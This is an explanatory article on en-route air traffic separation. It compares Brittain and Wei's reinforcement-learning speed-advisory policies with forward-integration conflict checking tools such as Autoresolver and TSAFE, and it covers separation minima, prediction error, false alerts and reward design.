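# Learned decentralised policies for aircraft separation en route, compared with forward-integration conflict checking

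## What does keeping aircraft apart en route involve?

En-route air traffic control keeps aircraft apart between the climb out of one airport and the descent towards the next. Human controllers do this from the ground by radar and radio, helped by software that predicts which aircraft will come too close. For decades engineers have tried to make software choose the instructions as well. The older approach, forward integration, computes each aircraft's future path step by step from its present state, its intended route and a model of how it flies, then checks possible changes of path until one stays clear of other traffic. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, proposed instead that each aircraft run its own copy of one neural network, trained in simulation, which advises it to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. They argued that this avoids "computationally expensive"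 forward integration because a trained network produces its advice quickly.

### Sectors and controllers

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with defined sides, a floor and a ceiling, and make one controller or a pair responsible for each. The London Area Control Centre's airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre merges and splits to balance the workload, so that between 5 and 15 merged groups are usually open at a time (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. EUROCONTROL (2026), the intergovernmental body that runs the Maastricht centre, counted 1,829,242 flights there in 2025, with an average of 5,600 a day between June and September.

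A flight crosses several sectors. It usually passes from the airport tower to approach control, area control and perhaps upper area control, then back through them in reverse order on the way down (De Rooij's 2025 dissertation, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*). At each boundary, the controller hands the flight to the next sector and asks the pilots to switch to its radio frequency. Neighbouring sectors agree beforehand on the level and point at which an aircraft will cross.

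Two people staff each Maastricht sector. The executive controller talks to the pilots and has final authority, while the coordinating controller deals with the neighbouring sectors and manages the executive's workload. London has a similar split between a tactical controller and a planning controller, though the planner is not always there.

The controller who talks to the pilots can give many kinds of instruction. For London, Pepper and colleagues list instructions that include flying direct to a named point, turning on to a heading, climbing or descending to a level (at once, or so as to reach it by a given point), and changing speed or rate of climb. The network that Brittain and Wei proposed can change only an aircraft's speed.

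Radar positions reach the London system about every six seconds. In that time, an airliner at a ground speed of 455 knots covers three-quarters of a nautical mile. Two such aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute. Waiting until they look close on the screen would leave a controller too little time to act, so much of the job is working out where aircraft will be some minutes ahead.

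### The separation minima

The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (305 metres) vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures from the basic training course at NATS, which runs en-route control in Britain. Either distance is enough, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart.

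In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the same 5-mile minimum for most en-route traffic. The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 10 miles at or above flight level 600 (roughly 60,000 feet), where few aircraft fly. It allows 3 miles up to flight level 230 (roughly 23,000 feet), but only if the control centre has defined the area for reduced separation in its directives and can display it on the controller's map. The position data must also be reliable, and the aircraft must appear with a special symbol. Unless the display is in a track-based mode, the aircraft must be within 40 nautical miles of the preferred radar, or within 60 if the radar is of a more precise type.

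Distance from the radar matters because a radar measures direction as an angle, and a small error in angle becomes a larger error in position further out. The range within which controllers can use 3-mile separation has grown as equipment has improved. At the time of the FAA's *Expansion of 3 NM Operations in ERAM Facilities* (2017), en-route centres could use it only out to 40 nautical miles from the sensor. Facilities controlling traffic near airports could by then use it out to 60 miles with one newer radar, after an FAA laboratory found that the radar performed as well as a model already approved to that distance. These changes make little difference to most airliners, which cruise well above 23,000 feet, where the minimum is 5 miles.

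### Conflict, loss of separation and near mid-air collision

Suppose two airliners at 34,000 feet are flying at 455 knots on routes that cross at right angles. They are more than 60 nautical miles apart now but are predicted to pass within 3 nautical miles of each other in six minutes. This is a conflict, which means a predicted loss of separation if nobody acts. If the controller has one of them climb 1,000 feet in good time, the conflict is resolved and the aircraft never lose separation.

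If nobody acts and the prediction is right, a loss of separation follows, because the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same altitude. They are still about 18,000 feet apart. A near mid-air collision is a much closer approach, and researchers often set the threshold at 500 feet, about a sixtieth of 5 nautical miles. A study that counted only near mid-air collisions would not count this encounter, so a result on one measure cannot be substituted for a result on the other. Some papers also use "conflict" to mean the loss of separation itself.

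Predictions are uncertain, which complicates the definition. Pepper and colleagues list the aircraft's mass, the airline's procedures, the pilots' intentions and local weather among the causes. A system can allow for this by requiring more separation the further ahead it checks. Hendrickx gives an example in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, from the requirements for ARGOS, an automated control system under development at Maastricht. The required distance is 5 nautical miles at the present moment, 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead. Two aircraft predicted to pass 7 nautical miles apart in eight minutes would fail that check, although that distance would be legal when they passed.

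Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS teaches trainee controllers to provide "ensured separation", which means arranging traffic so that aircraft will stay separated even if the controller issues no further instructions. In one of the course's examples, an aircraft is in conflict with another above it, and the controller climbs it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. The two then remain separated even if the wind shifts or the climb is slower than expected. Turning one aircraft just enough to miss the other by 5 nautical miles would not ensure separation in this way.

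### The layers of protection

Collision prevention starts well before a controller sees two aircraft converging. Planners regulate the flow of traffic, for instance by holding flights on the ground if too many would reach a sector together. Brittain and Wei describe an American scheme for busy arrival streams, in which a central planner spaces aircraft by giving each a time slot at a fixed point. Once aircraft are within a set "freeze horizon", nobody may change their order. They object that this could cause problems if one aircraft failed to cooperate. Such planning thins and orders the traffic, but someone must still resolve many individual encounters.

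Tactical separation deals with those encounters, typically some minutes before they would happen. The sector controller does this work, and the separation minima apply to it.

Airliners also carry collision avoidance equipment for when tactical separation has failed. The usual system, TCAS, exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. Some tens of seconds before a possible collision, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and pilots follow that instruction even when it conflicts with the controller's. TCAS is designed only to prevent collisions, not to restore the 5 nautical mile separation.

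Forward-integration checking and the learned policies that might replace it both belong to the middle layer, tactical separation, which is the concern here.

### Who chooses the instructions today

Human controllers decide how to keep aircraft apart en route. Carvell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, after more than five decades of research, no system in operation automates these decisions. They say present tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts "without offering suggestions of what actions to take".

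In March 2024, the Maastricht centre introduced LORD, a display based on research at TU Delft that shows safe and unsafe actions together (TU Delft, 2024). According to de Rooij, the controller sees which combinations of altitude and heading are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, and which aircraft block the other combinations. The controller still chooses the instruction. De Rooij places current operations at Level 0 on the European scale of automation, where software gathers and analyses information and people make all the decisions. LORD arguably already meets the description of Level 1, where software presents a range of possible solutions.

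ARGOS, a future system described in EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, would go much further. It would propose the best conflict-free solutions to the controller and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. De Rooij describes how ARGOS could take over work from the controller in stages. At first, ARGOS would draw up a plan for every flight and the controller would approve or reject it. Later, an algorithm would assign simple flights entirely to ARGOS and leave the complicated ones to the controller. In the most automated mode foreseen for use, ARGOS would handle all flights and alert the controller to any that fell outside its limits.

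ARGOS uses different methods from the 2019 proposal. According to Carvell and colleagues, it finds solutions using heuristics, which are rules of thumb written by people. Hendrickx lists several, including trying a direct route to the exit point, climbing as soon as possible and descending as late as possible. His requirements also include machine learning to estimate aircraft speeds and vertical rates. This improves the prediction, but ARGOS still uses the rules to choose the manoeuvre.

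ARGOS was still a prototype and not in operational use when Carvell and colleagues wrote. Development was evidently continuing in mid-2026, because EUROCONTROL's *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026) is a call for tenders for a programmer to work on the ARGOS interface, with a closing date of 22 June 2026.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

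The 2019 proposal uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Its terms can be explained with the example of an aircraft cruising towards a point where another route crosses its own, while a second aircraft approaches on that route.

The aircraft is the agent, or decision-maker. The state is the set of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, here the aircraft's own speed, its distance to the crossing, and the same figures for the other aircraft. An action is a choice open to the agent, here to slow down, hold speed or speed up. After each action, a simulator moves all the traffic forward by a few seconds and produces a new state and a reward. The reward is a number that the designers define in advance, for example −1 whenever the aircraft is within 5 nautical miles of another and 0 otherwise.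 They have to choose it carefully because training increases whatever it measures. The example reward would not penalise an aircraft for flying at its minimum speed all the way across the sector.

An episode is one complete run of the simulation, from the first aircraft entering to the last one leaving. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards over an episode, and usually gives later rewards less weight:

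total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. A loss of separation thirty steps ahead counts for about 4% of one happening now if γ is 0.9, and about 74% if γ is 0.99. Speed changes work slowly, since an aircraft that flies 20 knots slower for ten minutes ends up only 3.3 nautical miles behind where it would have been. A policy that controls speed alone therefore has to act early, but training with a low γ rewards early action only weakly.

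A real sector has far too many possible states to list an action for each, so a neural network replaces the list. A neural network is a large formula that multiplies its input numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and repeats this over several layers. For the aircraft at the crossing, the outputs are the probabilities of slowing down, holding speed and speeding up. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that actions that led to higher totals become more probable.

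Training takes a great many episodes and involves many losses of separation, so it can only happen in a simulator. Brittain and Wei used BlueSky, a simulator from TU Delft. Pepper and colleagues estimated that training needs many thousands of simulated hours, and built their model of London's airspace to run at up to 200 times real speed. At that speed, a thousand hours of traffic take five hours to simulate. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. Choosing an action then takes a single pass through the formula, without computing a future path, which accounts for the reduction in computation that Brittain and Wei claimed.

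## How does forward-integration conflict checking work?

Each time new radar positions arrive, a forward-integration checker predicts every aircraft's path several minutes ahead, compares the paths in pairs and flags any conflict. To resolve a conflict, it checks candidate trajectories (possible new paths) in the same way. Much of the published detail comes from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where Heinz Erzberger and his colleagues worked on both detection and resolution.

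### From radar position to predicted path

London's tracking system merges data from several kinds of radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast. According to Pepper and colleagues, it gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and velocity, and in some cases the level the pilots have selected. The predictor also needs the flight plan, the controller's instructions so far and a wind forecast. Without the plan, it would have to project an aircraft's path straight ahead, even if its route turns a minute later.

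The software then moves the aircraft forward in small steps of time. It treats the aircraft as a point mass, meaning a single point on which weight, lift, thrust and drag act, and ignores how the airframe rotates. Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, write the horizontal motion as:

dψ/dt = g tan φ / V

dx/dt = V sin ψ

dy/dt = V cos ψ

Here x and y are the position, ψ is the heading, V the airspeed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. Wind adds its velocity to the second and third lines.

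Climbs and descents follow from a balance of energy:

(T − D)V = mg dh/dt + mV dV/dt

T is thrust, D is drag, m is mass and h is altitude. Any surplus of thrust over drag goes into gaining height or speed. A jet flying at a steady 447 knots with 20,000 newtons of surplus thrust will climb at about 1,420 feet a minute if its mass is 65 tonnes, but at about 1,320 feet a minute if its mass is 70 tonnes. The airline knows the aircraft's mass, but software on the ground usually has to assume a value.

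Thrust and drag vary with aircraft type, so a predictor needs a performance database. EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), a standard choice, supplies the energy equations and the parameters for each type at each altitude. In level cruise at constant speed, thrust equals drag and both terms on the right of the energy balance are zero. Cruising aircraft are therefore the easiest to predict, because their trajectories depend mainly on airspeed, wind and route.

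### Comparing the paths in pairs

In *Design of a Conflict Detection Algorithm for the Center/TRACON Automation System*, Isaacson and Erzberger describe a program that was part of CTAS, a NASA set of tools for controllers. The program stored each predicted path as a list of positions and speeds 10 seconds apart, then measured the distance between two aircraft at matching times. An aircraft at 450 knots covers 1.25 nautical miles between entries, so the program could miss only a brief, marginal loss of separation.

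Checking every pair of aircraft takes a lot of computation because n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With 800 aircraft there are 319,600 pairs, and checking each one at 10-second steps over 20 minutes would take more than 38 million comparisons in each cycle.

Isaacson and Erzberger reduced this computation by first discarding pairs of aircraft whose altitude ranges stayed far enough apart throughout. That test removed 60 to 80% of pairs and took one-fortieth as long as a full comparison. They tried a similar test on horizontal ranges but dropped it because it saved too little. For the remaining pairs, the program skipped the early part of the paths if the aircraft started far apart. It assumed a closing speed of Mach 2 at sea level, about 22 nautical miles a minute, faster than two airliners would normally approach each other. Two aircraft 225 nautical miles apart would therefore need no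 check for the first ten minutes.

The program could also require more vertical distance between aircraft where prediction was harder. In one example, a controller asked for 3,000 feet while one aircraft was changing altitude and 1,000 feet when both were level.

Isaacson and Erzberger tested the search on live traffic from the Denver control centre, using a 1990s workstation. It processed more than 800 aircraft in under 10 seconds, within the 12-second radar cycle. That was more aircraft than they expected at peak for two such centres. The timing covers only the search. Separate processes computed the trajectories, and operators could run more of these as traffic grew. Testing a single proposed change of path is much quicker because only one path is new. With 800 aircraft it takes 799 comparisons, and CTAS repeated that check every second.

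### Straight-line extrapolation

The cheapest check skips the integration and assumes that both aircraft will hold their present speed and direction. Let D be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and V its relative velocity. At the closest point, the line between the aircraft is at right angles to V. The time t and distance d at closest approach are therefore:

t = −(D · V) / |V|²

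d = |D + tV|

The dot in the first line multiplies matching components and adds the results. A negative t means that the aircraft are already moving apart.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 450 knots. Aircraft A is 40 nautical miles west of a crossing point and flying east, while aircraft B is 43 nautical miles south of it and flying north. B's position relative to A is (40, −43), and its relative velocity is (−450, 450) knots. The formula gives the time to closest approach as t = 37,350 / 405,000 hours, or about 5.5 minutes. By then each aircraft has flown 41.5 nautical miles, so A is 1.5 past the crossing and B is 1.5 short of it. The distance between them is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 nautical miles. They lose separation about 25 seconds before this point.

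B will reach the crossing second, so it makes sense to slow B further. To pass 5 nautical miles from A, B must slow at once to about 408 knots, a cut of 42 knots. If the instruction comes two minutes later, the cut grows to about 65 knots. Slowing A instead would require a cut of almost 100 knots, even if made at once, because A would first have to lose its lead. A turn is far more efficient in this case. B can also restore the 5 nautical mile separation by turning left 6 degrees to pass behind A, if we ignore the time the turn takes.

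Short-term conflict alert, a common warning tool in control rooms, uses surveillance data and usually looks only one to two minutes ahead, according to the reference page *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*. Projecting an aircraft's path in a straight line is often adequate over so short a time, but it fails when the aircraft is about to turn, level off or begin a descent, because these changes can't be predicted from its current motion.

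### Modified voltage potential

The closest-approach formula can also produce a manoeuvre, as it does in modified voltage potential, a geometric rule named by analogy with the repulsion between like electric charges. *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) uses this rule as the benchmark for a learned policy and describes it as resolving conflicts with minimum deviation from the path.

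The rule uses the predicted positions of the two aircraft at their closest approach. Around the intruder is a circle whose radius is the separation minimum, and the rule finds the shortest displacement that would move the ownship to the edge of that circle. Dividing this displacement by the time left until closest approach gives a change of velocity, which the ownship adds to its current velocity.

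In the crossing example, B will pass 2.1 nautical miles south-west of A and needs to pass 2.9 nautical miles further out. Gaining that distance over 5.5 minutes requires a velocity change of 31 knots towards the south-west. B should therefore turn left by 3 degrees and slow by about 21 knots. A turn or a slowdown alone would have to be larger.

Aircraft A applies the same rule and gets a velocity change in the opposite direction, so it turns slightly left and speeds up by about 23 knots. Neither aircraft has to send the other a message. If both carry out the full manoeuvre, they pass nearly 8 nautical miles apart. With several intruders, the ownship adds up the velocity changes calculated for each one.

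The calculation is very short, but it resolves only immediate conflicts. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that rules for pairs of aircraft cannot predict the patterns that emerge as one avoidance manoeuvre leads to another. They were considering drones flying at far higher densities than airliners, where such knock-on conflicts would be much more common.

### Searching for a clear path with Autoresolver

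Autoresolver, the best-documented forward-integration resolver, checks whether a manoeuvre would cause new conflicts before accepting it. Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* describes the original version. A separate detector gives it a list of conflicts, each with a predicted time to loss of separation. For aircraft en route, Autoresolver normally waits to act until that time is 8 minutes or less, because earlier predictions are more likely to be false alarms.

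Autoresolver first matches the conflict to one of 12 types. It then ranks the manoeuvres to try, and the aircraft that should make them, using rules based partly on controllers' practice. Formulas give a rough version of the first manoeuvre, including where the aircraft rejoins its route. A trajectory engine integrates the equations of motion to turn this rough version into a path the aircraft can fly. The detector then compares that path with those of all other aircraft in the area. If it finds a conflict within the next 12 minutes, with either the original intruder or a third aircraft, Autoresolver tries the next manoeuvre.

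When both aircraft are flying straight and level, one method computes the smallest turn that clears the intruder by a set distance. Most conflicts do not meet its conditions, so Autoresolver relies more on a "path stretch", a detour that adds a chosen delay. To lose one minute at 450 knots, an aircraft must fly an extra 7.5 nautical miles. The turning points that add this distance lie on an ellipse, with the aircraft at one focus and the point where it rejoins its route at the other. If those two points are 100 nautical miles apart, a symmetrical detour leaves the direct line at about 22 degrees. Autoresolver tries angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees but skips any below the symmetrical one, so here it would start at 30. It tries left and right at each angle, and tries a longer delay if necessary.

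If nothing works, Autoresolver tries again every two minutes. As a last resort, it accepts a path that is free of conflicts for only five minutes.

Erzberger tested the algorithm in ACES, a NASA simulator, using flight plans for the Cleveland control centre from 21 April 2005. He then increased national traffic to roughly two and three times that day's level, and Cleveland's traffic grew by an even larger factor.

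| Traffic | Flights in 24 hours | Conflicts | Non-arrival conflicts resolved (average delay) | Arrival conflicts resolved (average delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 level | 7,000 | 830 | 100% (22 seconds) | 99% (76 seconds) |
| About double | 17,800 | 3,574 | 100% (25 seconds) | 90% (86 seconds) |
| About triple | 26,000 | 5,963 | 100% (31 seconds) | 94% (113 seconds) |

An arrival conflict here is one between two aircraft converging on the same entry point to an airport's airspace. Erzberger attributed the failures to resolve these conflicts to his 5-minute limit on delay and the number of aircraft heading for the same point. The perfect score elsewhere should be read with some caution, because ACES supplied both the simulated flights and the engine that predicted them, which probably exposed Autoresolver to much less prediction error than real traffic would. The score is stronger evidence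 that a clear path usually exists, even in dense traffic, and that the search can find it, than of how well Autoresolver would perform in real traffic.

The first version of the resolution algorithm stopped at the first trajectory that resolved the conflict. In *Automated Conflict Resolution, Arrival Management and Weather Avoidance for ATM*, Erzberger, Lauderdale and Chu changed it to collect several solutions and normally choose the one with the least delay. It could try up to about 128 trajectories for a conflict, though it often needed only one for each type of manoeuvre. It found more than one solution in 99% of en-route conflicts. For non-arrival conflicts, average delays fell to a few seconds at current traffic levels and about 10 seconds at triple those levels.

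Erzberger had called computing a full trajectory "computationally and logically complex", and the new version computed more trajectories. Erzberger and colleagues describe its running time as within acceptable limits in both fast-time and real-time simulations, but do not give it in seconds. The detector supplied a new list of conflicts about every 12 seconds, which suggests roughly how much time was available.

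In their results, changes of cruising speed made up only 7% of resolutions at current traffic and 4% at triple, and attempts at them seldom succeeded. Erzberger had already found that speed changes become less and less effective with less than 6 minutes to go, except in some cases where one aircraft follows another. Both findings count against relying on speed alone, as Brittain and Wei's network does.

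NASA has not used Autoresolver to control real traffic. Windhorst, Lauderdale and colleagues (2022) wanted to compare automated handling of arrivals at Newark with that of controllers. They found it infeasible to put the system in charge of real flights, so they ran the comparison in a fast-time simulation.

### The last two minutes

When Autoresolver cannot resolve a conflict, it hands the conflict over to a simpler program, the Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE). TSAFE deals with losses of separation less than about two minutes away, including those that arise when an aircraft leaves its expected path.

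At that range, the time an aircraft takes to turn matters. At 450 knots and a 15-degree bank, it turns with a radius of 11 nautical miles. A 30-degree bank reduces the radius to about 5. Erzberger and Heere include these arcs by assuming that each aircraft turns at a fixed bank and then flies straight at constant speed, which lets them use algebra instead of differential equations. They leave out speed changes because aircraft respond too slowly.

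In the main example, two aircraft are 17 nautical miles apart on perpendicular tracks and will pass 2 nautical miles apart in about 1.8 minutes. One of them can restore the minimum separation of 5 nautical miles by turning right 35 degrees to pass behind the other. If it turns left by about 20 degrees and then flies straight, the two collide. A left turn becomes reliably safe only at about 103 degrees. The algorithm tries a gentle turn by one aircraft first, then a steep one, then steep turns by both. If none of these preserves the minimum separation, it chooses the turns that keep the aircraft as far apart as possible.

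In *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace*, Paielli simulated what would have happened if TSAFE had intervened with altitude changes in 100 real losses of separation. The simulations used recorded tracks from cases that officials had attributed to controller error. To allow for uncertain climb rates, TSAFE computed a fast and a slow profile from BADA and accepted a manoeuvre only if both kept the aircraft vertically apart. It also assumed that pilots would take 10 seconds to respond.

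TSAFE resolved 84 of the 100 cases. When Paielli added or corrected altitude instructions that controllers had failed to enter properly in the computer, it resolved 94, so ten of the 16 failures came from poor information about what the aircraft were supposed to do. The 100 cases tend to be harder than routine conflicts, so TSAFE would probably resolve more than 84% of conflicts in ordinary traffic.

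In one case, two aircraft were approaching almost head-on at adjacent levels when the controller told the upper one to descend. They lost separation 39 seconds later. TSAFE detected the conflict and rejected the new altitude as soon as the controller entered it. Conflict Alert, the older American warning tool, could not detect the conflict until the descent began. In earlier tests, TSAFE had given timely warnings more consistently than Conflict Alert, with substantially fewer false alerts. However, Paielli and Bach describe TSAFE as a research prototype in *TSAFE Interface Control Document V 2.0*.

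### How predictions fail

Forward-integration conflict checking depends on the predicted path being close to the real one. Pepper and colleagues measured the prediction error for descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in London's airspace, during the week beginning 1 July 2019. They started each prediction from recorded positions, routes and instructions, then compared it with what the aircraft did. BADA's average error was 1,009 feet a minute in descent rate and 23 knots in airspeed. For a model that corrected BADA's thrust, drag and speed using local flights, the average errors were 566 feet a minute and 17 knots.

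An error of 1,009 feet a minute, if it persisted, would use up the whole vertical minimum in a minute, compared with about 1 minute 46 seconds for the local model's error. Pepper and colleagues explain that descents are the hardest phase to predict because airlines and airspace have their own procedures for them. BADA's parameters come from reference performance data and cannot reflect those procedures. The test was also fairly easy for both models because it used winds that meteorologists had reconstructed after the event, whereas a live system has only a forecast.

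Descent rate doesn't affect predictions for cruising aircraft, but errors in wind and speed still build up along the track. In the crossing example, the aircraft are predicted to pass 2.1 nautical miles apart. They would pass 2.8 apart if B's ground speed were 10 knots lower than predicted and 1.5 apart if it were 10 knots higher, which is a conflict in either case. The same error could turn a predicted pass at 5.5 nautical miles into a loss of separation, or lead a controller to move an aircraft that would have been safe.

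### False alerts and missed alerts

Isaacson and Erzberger define a false alert as a predicted conflict that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. A missed alert occurs when someone has to act to avoid a conflict that the software did not detect. False alerts waste fuel and controllers' time.

*False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from five control facilities to see whether frequent false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones. A closely related analysis of 495 alerts classed 45% as false, with rates from 28% to 58%, and found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts were ignoring true ones. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

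An upper-airspace system in West Africa had a much worse record. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) had experts review 315 short-term alerts from 11 months, and the experts judged 313 of them false. The causes were partly technical. False-alert rates for short-term warnings depend heavily on local equipment and settings, and they do not show how often a full trajectory prediction would be wrong.

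Looking further ahead can produce more false alarms. EUROCONTROL's Tactical Controller Tool gives controllers conflict information for the next 5 to 8 minutes. Alam, Lokan and colleagues report that, in simulation trials, large numbers of false alarms threatened to limit its safety benefit. They wanted to find a look-ahead time that would remove nuisance alerts but keep the genuine ones.

Missed alerts are harder to count, because no loss of separation occurs if a controller spots the problem first and resolves it. Isaacson and Erzberger worried less about missed alerts than about false ones, since the controller, the short-term warning and TCAS all remained as protection. That reasoning suits a tool that advises a person, but it would be much weaker for a system that chose the instructions itself.

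### Buffers and probabilities

The simplest way to allow for prediction error is to add a buffer to the required separation. Autoresolver adds a fixed 2 nautical miles to the 5-mile minimum when it tests a candidate trajectory, whereas the ARGOS buffer grows with the look-ahead. In the crossing example, a 7-mile requirement increases the turn B needs from 6 degrees to about 10, or the slowdown it needs from 42 knots to about 69.

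Buffers also help when pilots start a manoeuvre late. In *Effect of Conflict Resolution Maneuver Execution Delay on Losses of Separation*, Cone found that a delay could bring back a conflict that a turn should have resolved. The risk rose significantly when less than three minutes remained, and was greater for sharper turns. Adding 1.5 nautical miles of separation lowered the risk.

A fixed buffer treats every prediction as equally uncertain. The alternative is to estimate the probability of a loss of separation. Suppose the error in the predicted passing distance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 nautical miles. The crossing aircraft, predicted to pass 2.1 nautical miles apart, then have about a 93% chance of losing separation. If the standard deviation is 4 nautical miles, the chance is about 73%. A pair predicted to pass 6 nautical miles apart still has about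 a 31% chance under the smaller error, although a check without a buffer would classify it as safe.

CTAS used a calculation of this kind to hide predicted conflicts with a probability below 50% and mark those of 85% or more in yellow or red. It switched off the filter for conflicts less than 6 minutes away, so that controllers would see even the low-probability ones in time. The FAA's conflict probe has similar settings. According to *Evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements* (2016), they determine which potential conflicts raise an alert, and when. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but leads to later warnings or more missed alerts.

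Pepper and colleagues' local model can also generate many plausible paths for the same flight. It learns from past flights how speed, thrust and drag vary together, draws a random combination and integrates the result through BADA's energy equations, which keeps the path physically possible. A checker could repeat this for both aircraft and count how often they lose separation, though each repetition needs another integration. Pepper and colleagues compared generated descents of 737-800s with real ones held out of the training data. The distributions of time to reach the bottom of the descent differed by about 32 seconds, measured as the average shift needed to turn one into the other.

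## How does a learned policy choose an action?

Brittain and Wei called their 2019 system DD-MARL (Deep Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning). *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) presented its successor, D2MAV-A. Both systems issue speed advisories and learn from almost the same reward. They differ mainly in how their networks process input about the other aircraft.

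### What the ownship observes

Brittain and Wei built two small sectors in the BlueSky simulator. One has three routes with two intersections, and the other has two routes that merge into one. No aircraft may leave its route, so a route label and the distance left to its exit from the sector are enough to fix its position.

The network receives six numbers for each aircraft: the distance to the exit, the speed, the acceleration, the distance to the intersection, the route label and half the required separation. For each intruder it also receives its distance from the ownship and the full separation required between them. Brittain and Wei included the required separation so that aircraft types with different requirements could later share one network, but in their tests it was the same for every pair.

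The crossing pair from the previous section, with A flying east and B flying north, shows what this amounts to. Suppose that each route leaves the sector 60 nautical miles after the crossing. The copy of the network on board B then receives these values:

| Input | B (ownship) | A (intruder) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to exit | 103 nautical miles | 100 nautical miles |
| Speed | 450 knots | 450 knots |
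| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to intersection | 43 nautical miles | 40 nautical miles |
| Route label | 2 | 1 |
| Half the required separation | 1.5 nautical miles | 1.5 nautical miles |
| Distance between the two | – | 58.7 nautical miles |
| Required separation between the two | – | 3 nautical miles |

The table does not include aircraft headings, so it does not give the angle at which the routes cross. The network can only learn that angle during training, from how distances change on routes 1 and 2 of that particular sector. The table also omits wind and aircraft mass.

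A network of this kind needs a fixed number of inputs, but the number of aircraft in a sector changes. DD-MARL therefore includes only the nearest few eligible intruders, three in the tests, for a total of 30 inputs. To be eligible, an intruder must be on the ownship's route or on one that conflicts with it, and an intruder on a conflicting route must not yet have reached the intersection. Without the second rule, an aircraft that had already crossed and was flying away could take one of the three places. Brittain and Wei found these two rules critical for successful training.

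For the crossing pair, the second rule removes A from B's list before the two aircraft are closest. A reaches the crossing after 320 seconds, but they are closest at 332 seconds, when A is 1.5 nautical miles past the crossing. B is therefore penalised for being close to an aircraft that its inputs no longer include. The practical harm is probably small, because a speed change by B so late would have almost no effect on the encounter.

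The limit of three aircraft matters more, because A is 58.7 nautical miles from B and appears in B's list only if fewer than three eligible aircraft are nearer. In heavy traffic, B's neighbours on its route could fill the list until A was close.

### Three speeds, every 12 seconds

Every 12 seconds of simulated time, each aircraft chooses one of three target speeds: the lowest cruise speed the simulator allows for its type, its current speed, or the highest. It cannot choose the 6-degree left turn that would resolve the crossing conflict, or a climb of 1,000 feet.

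Brittain and Wei set the time between decisions at 12 seconds so that the traffic would change noticeably from one decision to the next. An aircraft at 450 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, link the interval to how often en-route radar updates positions. Twelve seconds is about twice the update interval of London's system.

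All the aircraft in the 2019 tests were Boeing 747-400s. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) uses Airbus A320s in the same simulator and gives the speed limits as 156 and 346 knots of calibrated airspeed, which is roughly what the pilot's airspeed indicator shows. At 34,000 feet, 346 knots calibrated would be about Mach 0.97, well above the A320's limit of Mach 0.82, so a real crew cruising at that height would have much less room to speed up.

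The policy can still reach speeds between the two limits by choosing "slow down" for a few turns and then "hold". Suppose that B loses one knot a second while slowing. Two advisories to slow down, followed by "hold", would leave it at 426 knots, and it would pass 3.7 nautical miles from A. Four would leave it at 402 knots, passing 5.2 nautical miles away. The network chooses again every 12 seconds without planning a final speed, so that speed results from the 28 choices it makes before the aircraft are closest.

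### The reward

After each step, every aircraft receives a reward that depends on d, its distance in nautical miles from the nearest other aircraft:

- −1 if d is less than 3
- −α + βd if d is at least 3 but less than 10
- 0 otherwise

Brittain and Wei set α to 0.1 and β to 0.005, so the reward is −0.085 at 3 nautical miles and rises to −0.05 just inside 10. The penalty applies only to the aircraft that come too close to each other, not to others in the sector.

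The paper uses "conflict" to mean an actual loss of separation, defined as any distance below 3 nautical miles, rather than a predicted one. A pass at 4 nautical miles would count as a success in this simulation but as a loss of separation in most real en-route sectors. The reward provides little incentive to leave more room than required. The next table adds up the discounted rewards B would receive in the crossing example if A holds its speed, no other aircraft is near and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the value Brittain and Wei used.

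| What B does | Closest distance | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Holds 450 knots throughout | 2.1 nautical miles | −1.88 |
| Slows for two decisions, then holds | 3.7 nautical miles | −0.47 |
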